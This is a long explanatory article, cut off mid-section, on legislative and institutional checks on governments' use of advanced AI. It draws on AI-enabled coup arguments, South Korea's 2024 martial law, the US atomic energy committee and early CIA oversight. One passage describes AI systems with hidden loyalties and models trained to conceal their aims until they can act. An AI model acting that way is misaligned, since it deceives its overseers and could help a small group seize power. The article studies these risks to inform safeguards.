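# Checks on government control of powerful AI: secrecy, legislative oversight and limits on concentration

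## Why does government control of advanced AI need checks?

Checks on government control of AI are the laws and institutions that let people outside the executive learn how a government uses its most capable AI systems and restrain that use. The executive is the president or government and the departments, armed forces and agencies under them. Democracies already have such checks on their armies, police and spies, but it is uncertain how well these would work for AI. Governments have begun to use AI in those same services, where secrecy keeps most outsiders away, and AI may take over work that only people could do before.

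Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the firmest evidence of their capabilities comes from hacking. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster of the two, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the institute had been testing a model on a small, weakly defended network as recently as April. The December test favoured the attackers because the institute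 had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Evidence on military use is thinner. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, mentions reports that Anthropic's model Claude played a part in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and helped with targeting during the military engagement with Iran. It gives no detail on what Claude did in either case.

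OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train frontier models, and they own the models they build. The American government is their customer, but under an executive order, parts of the government get access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do.

### Four powers of oversight

In practice, oversight consists of four separate powers held by a body outside the chain of command: to learn what the executive is doing and question it, to be consulted before it decides, to stop or correct an act, and to punish or replace the people responsible.

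A body can hold one of these four powers without the others. A committee that receives secret briefings knows a great deal but may be unable to stop anything. A court can halt a programme only if somebody who knows about it brings a case. Voters can replace a government, but only years later, and only over what they have found out. How much a check helps therefore depends on which of the four powers it gives, to whom, and how early.

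A democracy's existing tools cover the four powers unevenly. Subpoenas (orders that compel testimony or documents), audits and the press all support the power to know. Confirmation votes give a legislature a say before an appointment, but not before the appointee's later decisions. Legislatures can forbid a use of AI by statute or deny it money in the budget, and courts can order it to end. Criminal trials, impeachment and elections can punish or remove the people responsible.

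Secrecy hampers all of these tools in security matters, and AI adds further practical gaps. Contracts often forbid the developer to retain any data, as Forethought's policy post points out, so the company can't easily notice misuse of its model. Legislatures often lack both the access and the technical capacity to check for misuse themselves.

### The people a ruler needs

Alongside the formal checks on leaders, there is an informal one in their need for other people's cooperation. A president needs people to guard a ministry, read intercepted messages or arrest a rival, and those people can refuse, delay or leak. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI to do what once required many people's cooperation.

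One argument for checks starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and a working population, which spreads power through society whether they want it to or not. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A plotter would therefore have to win over many people who each expect the plot to fail.

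AI systems that surpass human experts and can control robots could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup requires. Armies would adopt them for fear of falling behind a rival, and ministries to save money. Some leaders would prefer a workforce that does not question orders. Once enough people had been replaced, someone plotting a coup would no longer need to persuade anyone to help. The replacement need not be complete, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other units from intervening.

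A milder version of the argument involves no coup. Governments lack the staff to use many of their legal powers in full. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents, or watch far more people. This wider surveillance is already under way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale.

Davidson and colleagues name three conditions that would make a coup more likely.

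**AI loyal only to institutional leaders.** In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The makers train them to follow both the law and the president, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. Nobody has planned a coup, but the robots could be used for one. Carefully drafted rules would only partly solve this, because someone must still decide what a robot should do when a court and the president disagree about what is legal.

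An AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else, most probably an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that such deception was basic and easy to detect, and that it would be hard to build into a prominent model unnoticed. They expect that to change once AI does most AI development, because fewer humans would be watching and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next.

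A few people might have exclusive access to AI tools for hacking, weapons design or political strategy that are far better than anyone else's. Rising costs reduce the number of developers that can compete. Each developer also has good security reasons to limit who can use its strongest models, and a head of state can demand an exemption on national security grounds. The usual remedies are to share access more widely and to have several independent suppliers.

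Of the three conditions, exclusive access is closest to current practice, because governments and developers already use models that the public cannot. The other two depend on armies and ministries handing far more of their work to AI than they have so far.

### South Korea's martial law, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television, then withdrew it about six hours later. That night and its aftermath tested all four powers of oversight and showed how much they depended on the conduct of soldiers.

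Requirements to consult the cabinet and notify the legislature both failed to check President Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea. Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before such a declaration and the president to notify the National Assembly without delay. According to the Constitutional Court's April 2025 verdict (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), Yoon briefly told the prime minister and nine ministers about his plan, gave them no chance to express a view, and did not notify the Assembly as the law required. Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence based partly on his denial of the ministers' right to deliberate.

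South Korea's National Assembly was able to use its power to end martial law, but only narrowly. A majority of the Assembly can lift martial law, so the president's plan required keeping the members out. Police sealed the gates, and some lawmakers climbed the walls. Soldiers broke through the windows at about 00:36, and the session opened twelve minutes later. At 01:02, all 190 members present voted to end martial law. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) records that 18 of them were from the president's own party. The troops began to withdraw nine minutes after the vote.

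With margins that thin, the officers who had stalled earlier in the evening mattered a great deal. Yoomin Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, names several of them in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025):

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the troops' helicopters into Seoul's airspace, because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. That cost them 40 minutes.
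- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to bring the lawmakers out, told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands.
- Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six fellow military lawyers objected to seizing the election commission's servers.
- Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, ignored a direct call from the president to help with arrests.

A South Korean general told local news that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out because it was "clearly an illegal act", according to Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024). Soldiers sent to the election commission ate instant noodles in a nearby convenience store to use up time, according to a lawmaker's account in The Korea Times (2024).

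Resistance was uneven. The national police chief did not act on the arrest list but did send the police who blocked the Assembly, and a court later sentenced him to 12 years in prison. Troops at the election commission took no servers, but they confiscated staff members' phones and recorded the computer systems. The columnist Wang Son-taek writes in *Who do the soldiers stand for?* (2025) that most of the generals tried to carry out their orders, while field officers stalled. Wang thinks the plan would probably have succeeded if they had not. The Constitutional Court reached a similar conclusion, finding that the Assembly could vote so promptly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

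The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none. A criminal court then sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, which he is appealing. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23, for sending drones into North Korea to manufacture a crisis before the insurrection, according to AFP's *South Korea cuts ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol's jail term for drone flights* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* reports that prosecutors have indicted 75 people and that five senior commanders received between nine and 18 years in their first trials.

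The prospect of punishment may also have influenced the officers that night. Amnesty International attributes their refusals to the trials that followed the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, which had taught them that unlawful orders lead to prosecution. Motives are hard to establish from outside, but several officers stalled and asked for legal grounds instead of openly mutinying, which fits this explanation.

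Suppose the forces had instead been machines built to obey the president. No country has such a force, so the comparison is an inference. The effect on the helicopters is the hardest to judge. An automated airspace controller with a rule that every flight must state its purpose would have refused them, as Colonel Kim did, but anyone with authority over the rule could have waived it in seconds, whereas Kim's superiors had to persuade him. The rest is clearer. The machines would have crossed the bridge and entered the chamber. The counterintelligence commander, who had to ask other agencies to locate 14 people, could have used a surveillance system instead. The Assembly's resolution ended the siege because armed people treated it as binding, but the machines would have stayed until the president recalled them.

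Automation would not have changed the Assembly's legal powers or the lawmakers' willingness to climb walls. The courts, if they were still operating, could have tried the president afterwards. But fear of prosecution would have restrained only the few people giving orders.

South Korea has responded by strengthening soldiers' role as a check on unlawful orders. Asia Today's *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다* reports that the Assembly has made instruction in the constitution compulsory for soldiers so that they can recognise such orders. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders* reports that the ministry is also considering a procedure for challenging them and, in certain cases, refusing them. Meanwhile, the army has begun trials of squads that combine soldiers with drones, legged robots and autonomous vehicles, according to OECD's *South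 Korean Army Tests AI-Enabled Manned-Unmanned Combat Squads* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database. These squads still include people who can refuse orders, but a right of refusal protects less as the number of soldiers falls, unless the machines have an equivalent safeguard, such as being trained to follow the law.

### Objections to the argument

Much of this argument depends on AI that does not exist. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that all three of their conditions require systems far more advanced than those of April 2025. Progress since then has been uneven across the routes they describe. Hacking has advanced quickly, as the British tests show, but breaking into one simulated network falls far short of seizing an army's weapons. Robots that could replace an infantry battalion remain a forecast. Davidson and colleagues argue for acting early because the capabilities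 could arrive quickly, while rules that reliably prevent coups without serious drawbacks seem difficult to design. This is a reason to prepare safeguards now, but not to treat a robot coup as imminent. The milder worries about surveillance and selective enforcement are easier to defend on present evidence.

A related doubt is whether concentrated power would lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration must explain why the available means of correction would fail. The coup argument explains this for corrections that work through soldiers and officials, because AI would replace them. It explains less well why courts, elections and a hostile press would fail, since someone would first have to overpower or evade them.

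Checks may also slow a democracy down while its rivals press ahead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and cheaper machines should replace human operators, and that failing to adopt them may look irresponsible. Forethought's policy post accepts that checks can cause such delays, and therefore favours safeguards that barely affect performance, such as automatic logs of how officials use AI. This answer works well for logging but is weaker for rules that require a human decision before every use of force, because those rules are meant to slow decisions down. For such rules, the arms control paper suggests that countries might each insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, since a rival's unchecked machines endanger everyone. Countries would need a way to verify that agreement.

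Davidson and colleagues argue that checks are useful even though a leader determined to seize power could try to remove them first. A leader cannot remove every safeguard alone, they say, and many would-be usurpers act only when they see an opportunity. South Korea's experience partly supports them. When President Yoon declared martial law, he disregarded the duty to consult but could not remove the National Assembly's power to lift it.

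Finally, the people who operate a check have interests of their own. Yoon justified martial law partly by citing the opposition's 22 impeachment motions against officials, and the Constitutional Court acknowledged concern that the Assembly was using impeachment as a political weapon. The judges said that such abuse had ordinary remedies, including their own review of each impeachment, and did not justify sending troops. One judge proposed a legal limit on how often the Assembly may reintroduce a failed motion. Opposition lawmakers have raised a similar objection to the soldiers' right of refusal, because they fear it could disrupt the chain of command.

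Partisanship also helps drive oversight. Forethought counts a Congress controlled by the president's opponents as a reason for optimism, because rivals have a motive to investigate. The result is harder to dismiss when members of the president's own party support it. When South Korea's parliament voted to lift martial law, the opposition had 172 votes in the chamber, enough to do it alone, but the 18 members of President Yoon's party who joined them made it much harder to call the vote a partisan manoeuvre.

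## How was the atomic bomb placed under civilian and congressional control?

The closest American precedent for checks on a powerful and secret technology is the law Congress wrote for the atomic bomb. The Army built the bomb during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project, which almost nobody in Congress knew about. Officials hid its funding in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four congressional committees approved the requests on behalf of the rest of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2004 study *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced this arrangement with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and a congressional committee to oversee it, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

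### The May–Johnson bill and the scientists' campaign

The first serious proposal was a War Department bill sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. President Harry Truman urged Congress to pass it on 3 October 1945. Under the bill, a part-time commission and a powerful full-time administrator would have controlled all atomic research, raw materials, plants and patents. The administrator and his deputy would normally be civilians, but the president could appoint military officers in some circumstances. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of public hearings, and the witnesses included General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project.

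Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a petition from researchers in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They warned that the new body would not answer to the president or anyone else, and would be "virtually immune from outside criticism" because its own security rules could keep its policies secret. The scientists also disliked the penalties, which included up to five years in prison for sharing atomic information. They thought these would drive young researchers out of the field and cut American laboratories off from colleagues abroad.

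But scientists were divided over the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable. Its opponents were mostly less famous and had little political experience. The physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress, while the Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill. The opponents founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary, and won the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions. According to TIME's *The Atomic Age*, some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. May gave them a second day of hearings, on 18 October, but his committee still approved the bill in November.

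The Senate was more receptive. Several senators did not want the Senate's Military Affairs Committee to handle atomic energy, because that would suggest it was only a weapon. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee instead. He became its chairman and held weeks of hearings, at which scientists taught the members some physics. On 20 December he introduced a rival bill that put a civilian agency in charge.

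By then Truman had privately stopped supporting the May–Johnson bill. The National WWII Museum attributes this to the public outcry and a critical analysis by one of his advisers. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, says the White House feared that the bill strengthened the military at the president's expense, especially because it limited his power to dismiss the administrator and the commissioners. Both explanations may be right. If the second is, Truman supported civilian control partly to protect his own authority, and a reform with that motive was unlikely to produce many checks on presidents.

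General Groves complained that McMahon's bill had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role. The American Physical Society notes that a spying incident in February 1946 led to changes in the secrecy provisions, and the final version carried heavy penalties for revealing nuclear secrets. The Senate also added a committee through which the armed forces could press their views. The House voted down an attempt to send the bill back to May's committee and approved it in July by more than three to one. Truman signed it on 1 August.

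During the floor debates, members of Congress barely discussed the new joint committee and talked mostly about patents, business and whether the commission could keep secrets. Some were uneasy about the commission's powers. Representative Clare Boothe Luce described members as torn between distaste for its "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security without it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this unease helps explain why Congress accepted such a strong committee to oversee the commission.

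### A state monopoly under civilian management

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five full-time commissioners in charge and barred them from holding any other job. The president nominated them, and the Senate had to confirm them. After an initial period they served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A General Advisory Committee of nine part-time civilians advised them on scientific matters.

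These commissioners ran a state monopoly on fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that fuels a bomb. The Act made it illegal for anyone else to own a plant that could produce enough of it for a weapon. All fissile material in the country became the commission's property, and the government compensated the previous owners. Researchers could borrow it, but only in amounts too small for a bomb. The Act also cancelled existing patents on inventions useful solely for making fissile material or atomic weapons.

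The commission owned the plants, but private contractors could operate them, as they had during the war. In return, they had to accept frequent inspections, submit any reports the commission asked for and get its permission before subcontracting.

The armed forces could still influence the commission through the Military Liaison Committee, whose members came from the War and Navy Departments. The commission had to consult them on all military matters, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. If they objected to a decision, they could take it to their department's secretary, who could appeal to the president for a final ruling. A military officer also headed the commission's division for military applications.

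The Act's civilian provisions restrained the military much more than they restrained the president. He decided how much fissile material to produce each year, and the commission could make weapons only with his express consent, renewed at least annually. He could also order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. None of these decisions needed a vote in Congress.

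### How custody passed to the military

Finished bombs stayed with the commission unless the president ordered otherwise. The armed forces could not use weapons they did not hold, so this arrangement gave Truman practical control over their use. The law did not specify who could order an attack (*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on The President and the Bomb, a website about nuclear command).

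The military repeatedly asked for custody of the weapons. In July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal and other officials met Truman and argued that soldiers needed to become familiar with the bomb and that command should be unified. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because using it would have the widest diplomatic consequences. Truman left the weapons with the commission. According to a record of the meeting held by the National Security Archive, he said that the decision to use the bomb was his responsibility and would remain so.

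Truman loosened civilian custody of the bomb slightly during the Korean War. In 1950 he let the military move bomb casings without their nuclear cores to bases abroad. In April 1951, without consulting the commission first, he approved the transfer of some complete weapons, which went to Guam. According to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, the military never held more than nine complete bombs while he was in office.

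Under President Dwight Eisenhower, the commission lost custody of almost all the remaining weapons. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which a White House aide sent to the national security adviser in 1961, came with a short history of these transfers, condensed from a paper by the commission's chairman. In 1953 Eisenhower released nuclear cores to match the casings already overseas. The commission resisted handing over hydrogen bombs, and in 1955 he let it keep custody of dispersed weapons of a certain yield, which is still secret. A year later, however, the commission agreed to appoint military officers as its "custodians", which made its custody of those weapons largely nominal. Eisenhower also ordered that the entire stockpile pass to the military automatically in an emergency. By fiscal years 1960 and 1961, presidential directives left the commission with less than 10 per cent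 of the weapons.

According to *The President and the Bomb*, custody passed from civilians to the military because newer bombs had their cores sealed inside, so civilians could no longer store the essential part separately, and because planners feared a war that would leave no time for a handover. Presidents still claimed the sole right to order an attack. But civilian custody had restrained the armed forces only as long as the president wanted it to, and Congress had no vote on ending it.

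### The powers of the Joint Committee

Only the Joint Committee stood outside the chain of command. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. A party that controlled both chambers could therefore outnumber its opponents by at most ten to eight. The committee decided by a simple majority of its 18 members, without counting each chamber's votes separately.

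Membership of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was attractive because legislators could keep their other committee seats and serve without a time limit. Leaders tended to appoint senior legislators, several of them from the armed services and foreign relations committees, and these members stayed for years. Senators held the chair until 1953, after which it alternated between the chambers.

The committee was strong because it combined several powers that Congress usually divides. Every bill mainly about atomic energy, military or civilian, had to go to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. It sent the same bill to both chambers, and if they passed different versions, its own members usually negotiated the compromise. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the programme's annual authorisation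 bills needed a formal conference.

The committee also had an unusually strong right to information. The Act required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", so the committee could learn about decisions while they were still pending. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Department of Defense's atomic work and required every other agency to supply any atomic information the committee requested. Officials found the duty harder to ignore because it was set by statute rather than by a congressional resolution.

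Senator Stuart Symington's experience shows how much this right mattered. He had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years and also sat on Foreign Relations, yet he did not know how many atomic weapons the United States had or where they were. The military had refused to tell his foreign relations subcommittee where it kept them overseas. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

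A committee needs staff to understand such information. In 1946 Congress limited most committees to four professional and six clerical employees. The Joint Committee could hire whomever it thought necessary and borrow people and facilities from the agencies it oversaw. Its staff averaged about 20 employees and included lawyers as well as specialists in military and civilian matters.

Finally, the committee gained the power to hold up decisions. Under the 1946 Act, the commission had to send Congress a report on any new industrial use of atomic energy, then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days before issuing a licence. From 1951 it also had to give the Joint Committee 30 days' notice of any proposed exchange of secret nuclear data with other countries. Later amendments added waiting periods for agreements with allies, long-term electricity contracts, certain payments to contractors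 and decisions about classification. The Congressional Research Service treats these provisions as part of the committee's legislative veto, a rule that lets legislators block an executive act without passing a law. The committee often got its way just because the commission knew the committee could object.

### The hydrogen bomb, the submarine and the reactors

The Joint Committee made little use of these powers for its first three years. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the US government had to decide whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee and most of the commissioners opposed a crash programme. Senator McMahon, who was chairing the Joint Committee again, pressed Truman to go ahead, and Truman ordered the work in January 1950. The Joint Committee also published material for a wider readership, including *The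 Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), a collection of technical and background information.

The political scientist H. L. Nieburg wrote in 1962 that the committee had received credit for the decision itself. That seems too generous, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted the bomb and Truman made the final decision. Still, the committee used its full access and independent view to push a cautious agency towards a bigger weapon.

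The same was true of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine. Nieburg credits the committee with saving the project from hostile senior naval officers. The committee thus overruled one part of the military on behalf of another. When Senator Symington joined the committee two decades later, he was disturbed by Admiral Hyman Rickover's influence within it. Rickover ran the nuclear submarine programme and was seeking billions of dollars for more nuclear-powered ships.

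The Joint Committee's sharpest conflict with a president was over civilian reactors. From 1955 the committee wanted to build them faster than the Eisenhower administration did. Congress now had to authorise the commission's construction projects before funding them, and the committee wrote the authorising bills. From 1957 it used those bills to start projects that the administration opposed, regardless of the president's budget ceilings.

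Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission and also advised Eisenhower on atomic energy, tried to withhold some information from the committee, arguing that his advice to the president was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson led a furious response. Strauss declined a second term in 1958, and the senators on the committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how to run the commission. McCone later sided with the committee even against the president's budget policies.

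The committee could question the executive, be consulted in advance, delay many executive decisions and influence who held office. But when committee members disagreed, a determined chairman of the commission could prevail, as Dixy Lee Ray did in 1973 when she reorganised the agency's staff against some members' wishes.

### The case against the committee

Critics objected more to the committee's purposes than to any weakness. In the standard study of the committee, published in 1961, the legal scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal called its "positive sense of mission" its essential feature. Members believed in nuclear power and wanted more of it. They defended the commission against other committees and settled most policy differences with it in private. In 1960 one member, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained that nobody could say clearly which decisions belonged to the committee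 and which to the commission.

Local interests may have strengthened this enthusiasm. Green and Rosenthal counted 37 committee members between 1947 and 1960, 15 of them from the Mountain and Pacific states, which had large atomic installations such as Los Alamos in New Mexico and Hanford in Washington. They saw a fair regional balance and few quarrels over local contracts, but such quarrels can be rare because every member benefits from a growing programme.

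Members rarely dissented. Hosmer said that they tried to write reports everyone could accept and published separate opinions only over fundamental differences. The rule on party balance did little to encourage dissent because the two parties agreed on the main goal, so a balanced committee could include opponents of the president's party without including anyone who doubted the programme.

Secrecy made matters worse by giving the committee's 18 members the same advantage over the rest of Congress that they had over the executive. Most legislators knew little about atomic energy, and from 1954 the committee could classify information that originated with it. Both chambers received a single finished proposal instead of competing ones. Green and Rosenthal found that negotiations between the committee and the executive had in effect replaced public debate on many important questions, and that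 the committee itself was largely exempt from congressional control.

### The end of the commission and the committee

These weaknesses mattered more once nuclear power became a commercial industry, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had made possible. The commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety, and safety campaigners called this a conflict of interest. By the early 1970s some members of the Joint Committee had doubts too. In late 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that split the commission in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety and licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development, including weapons.

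The Joint Committee both promoted and supervised nuclear energy, and its rivals in Congress began to take over its work. In October 1974 the House gave its Interior Committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause published a study portraying the Joint Committee as a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped the committee of its powers in January 1977, and in August the two chambers voted to abolish it. Supporters of abolition wanted more attention to health, the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons.

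The committee's abolition may have been the most effective check, although it came late. Congress could correct a committee that had grown too close to its subject only after commercial reactors had brought that subject into public view. Citizens could see power stations and worry about their waste, but they had no similar way to examine the committee's work on weapons.

### How *INS v. Chadha* ended the legislative veto

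Six years later, the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made the committee harder to recreate. Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, to stay in the United States, and the House of Representatives had overturned their decision by its own resolution. The immigration statute permitted this, but the Court held it unconstitutional because the House had changed a person's legal rights. Congress can do that only by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the president to sign or veto.

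The reasoning also ruled out vetoes by both chambers acting without the president, or by a single committee. Congress may still require the executive to announce a decision and then wait 30 or 90 days. To block the decision, legislators must pass a law in that time, and if the president vetoes the law, they need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Before 1983 Congress could stop a president by objecting, but now he can proceed if a third of one chamber, plus one member, supports him.

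The Congressional Research Service mentions a partial substitute, the reports with detailed instructions that committees attach to the spending bills they write. Agencies have reason to follow these instructions because the same committees will decide their next budget. This works better for programmes that need new money every year than for a single urgent decision.

### Verdicts on the model

Green and Rosenthal judged the committee probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. They also thought that with ordinary committees the country would have invested much less in atomic energy and had less advanced technology. They are persuasive about the committee's influence, but they measure its success partly by how much the programme grew. A committee meant to restrain a government would need to be judged by a different standard, such as how often it uncovered an abuse or prevented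 a dangerous decision, and there is much less evidence that this one did either.

It is unclear how much of this influence came from the law itself. Nieburg thought that the committee succeeded because presidents were unable or unwilling to assert an effective claim of their own. The Congressional Research Service likewise stresses personalities and circumstances, noting that Congress did not set out to create such a powerful body. In every Congress during the committee's life, one party controlled both chambers, so nobody knows how the committee would have coped with a divided Congress.

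The idea of a joint committee returned after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". In 2004 it recommended either a joint intelligence committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or separate House and Senate committees that could both authorise programmes and control their funding. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, the Senate's historian supported the atomic committee's reputation, saying that it had the staff and authority it needed. A senior Republican aide scornfully predicted that nobody would want to serve on a joint committee and that it would weaken oversight. Later that year the Senate reorganised its committees and both chambers passed bills to reform the intelligence agencies, but neither adopted the joint model.

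The record of the existing intelligence committees supports the sceptics. The rules that created them in the 1970s copied the phrase "fully and currently informed" from the atomic law, yet the 9/11 Commission found their oversight inadequate. The phrase was effective in 1946 partly because a single committee controlled all the relevant legislation and most other legislators left the subject to it. The Congressional Research Service doubts that members would defer in the same way on intelligence, which interests nearly all of them.

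### What depended on the state monopoly

Some of these controls worked only because the government owned the technology. One agency held the plants, the material and at first the bombs, so a duty to report on its activities covered almost everything worth knowing. The 90-day wait worked because no company could lawfully go ahead without a licence. Control over construction budgets gave the committee leverage because the commission could not raise money from investors. Custody depended on a limited number of physical objects that guards could lock away. None of this carries over easily to frontier models, which companies build with their own money and can copy like any other software.

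Other parts did not depend on ownership. Congress can give a committee a balanced membership, expert staff and the right to see secrets whoever owns the technology, and the Senate can question nominees about how they intend to use it. The 1954 extension to the Department of Defense is probably the most useful precedent, because it covered the department's use of atomic energy as well as its development. Congress could impose the same duty on a department that rents an AI model from a company. The department could then report how it used the model, but it could pass on only what the company had disclosed about how the model was trained and who else had access to it.

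## How did Congress lose and regain sight of the secret agencies created after 1947?

In 1946 Congress set up a strong committee to oversee the atomic programme, but when it created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) a year later, it set up no comparable committee. For almost three decades a few senior legislators supervised the agency informally and learned little about its operations. Congress began to fix this in 1974, and most of today's system of intelligence oversight took shape by 1991.

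### The "other functions" clause

The National Security Act of 1947 created the CIA, a secretary of defense and the National Security Council, in which the president meets senior officials to discuss foreign and defence policy. Congress distrusted centralised power. According to a history held by the National Security Archive, its precautions included denying the CIA law enforcement powers and keeping the armed services' intelligence divisions independent of the agency. Neither of these precautions helped Congress find out what the CIA was doing.

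The Act did not mention covert action, operations to influence events abroad while concealing the American role. It gave the CIA five duties, mostly advising the Council and evaluating intelligence. The last, a catch-all, required the agency to perform "other functions and duties" related to intelligence and national security whenever the Council told it to, according to the text kept by the Ford Library. In September 1947 the agency's lawyer, Lawrence Houston, advised that Congress had not had sabotage or subversion in mind. He later accepted that an order from the president and money from Congress would be enough to authorize such operations.

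The Council soon gave such an order. Today in Civil Liberties History's *National Security Council Issues First Covert Action Order to CIA* describes how the Council secretly authorised psychological operations against Soviet influence, and how the CIA then spent millions of dollars to sway the Italian election of April 1948. A broader order that June covered sabotage and support for resistance movements, and required that the government be able to plausibly deny its involvement.

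*The Sources of CIA Authority*, a 1975 review of the agency's legal basis by the presidential Rockefeller Commission, concluded that Congress had expected the CIA to take part in all aspects of foreign intelligence, including collecting it. But influencing an election goes well beyond collecting intelligence, and for 27 years the executive alone decided what the clause allowed.

### A hidden budget and a few trusted legislators

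Congress waited until 1949 to settle how the CIA could spend money. Teaching American History's *The Central Intelligence Act of 1949* attributes the delay to uncertainty about what kind of agency the CIA should be. The CIA Act let other departments transfer funds to the agency, so that its budget could be hidden in theirs, and exempted it from laws on disclosing staff numbers and salaries. For confidential purposes, the director could account for spending with only a signed certificate. As president, George Washington had a similar fund for secret diplomacy, which he could spend on his own signature.

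Today in Civil Liberties History compares this provision with the Constitution's requirement that the government publish a regular account of all public money. William Richardson, a taxpayer, sued on the ground that the provision violated that requirement. In 1974 the Supreme Court dismissed his case 5–4 because he had suffered no particular injury himself, so it never decided whether the secret budget was lawful.

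The CIA's annual budget rose from $52 million in 1950 to $587 million in 1953, according to The Cipher Brief's *BOOK REVIEW* of a history of the agency's funding. The agency also kept an emergency reserve, which started at $4 million in 1949 and carried over from year to year. Such a reserve weakens Congress's control of spending because the agency can start an operation without asking for new money.

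Small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees in each chamber supervised the CIA. In some years they held no hearing on its budget. They did receive briefings (the agency counted 23 to congressional committees in 1958), but these often concerned world events or the agency's failure to predict them. A review published by the CIA reports that the historian David Barrett found no record of the agency briefing Congress in advance on any specific covert action before the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Barrett suspects that the subcommittees' leaders heard about some other covert actions after the press had begun to speculate.

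Many legislators preferred not to know more. In 1956 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a joint intelligence committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who already helped supervise the CIA, objected that there were matters he would rather not hear about. The Senate rejected the proposal by 59 votes to 27.

### The scandals of 1974 and the Church Committee

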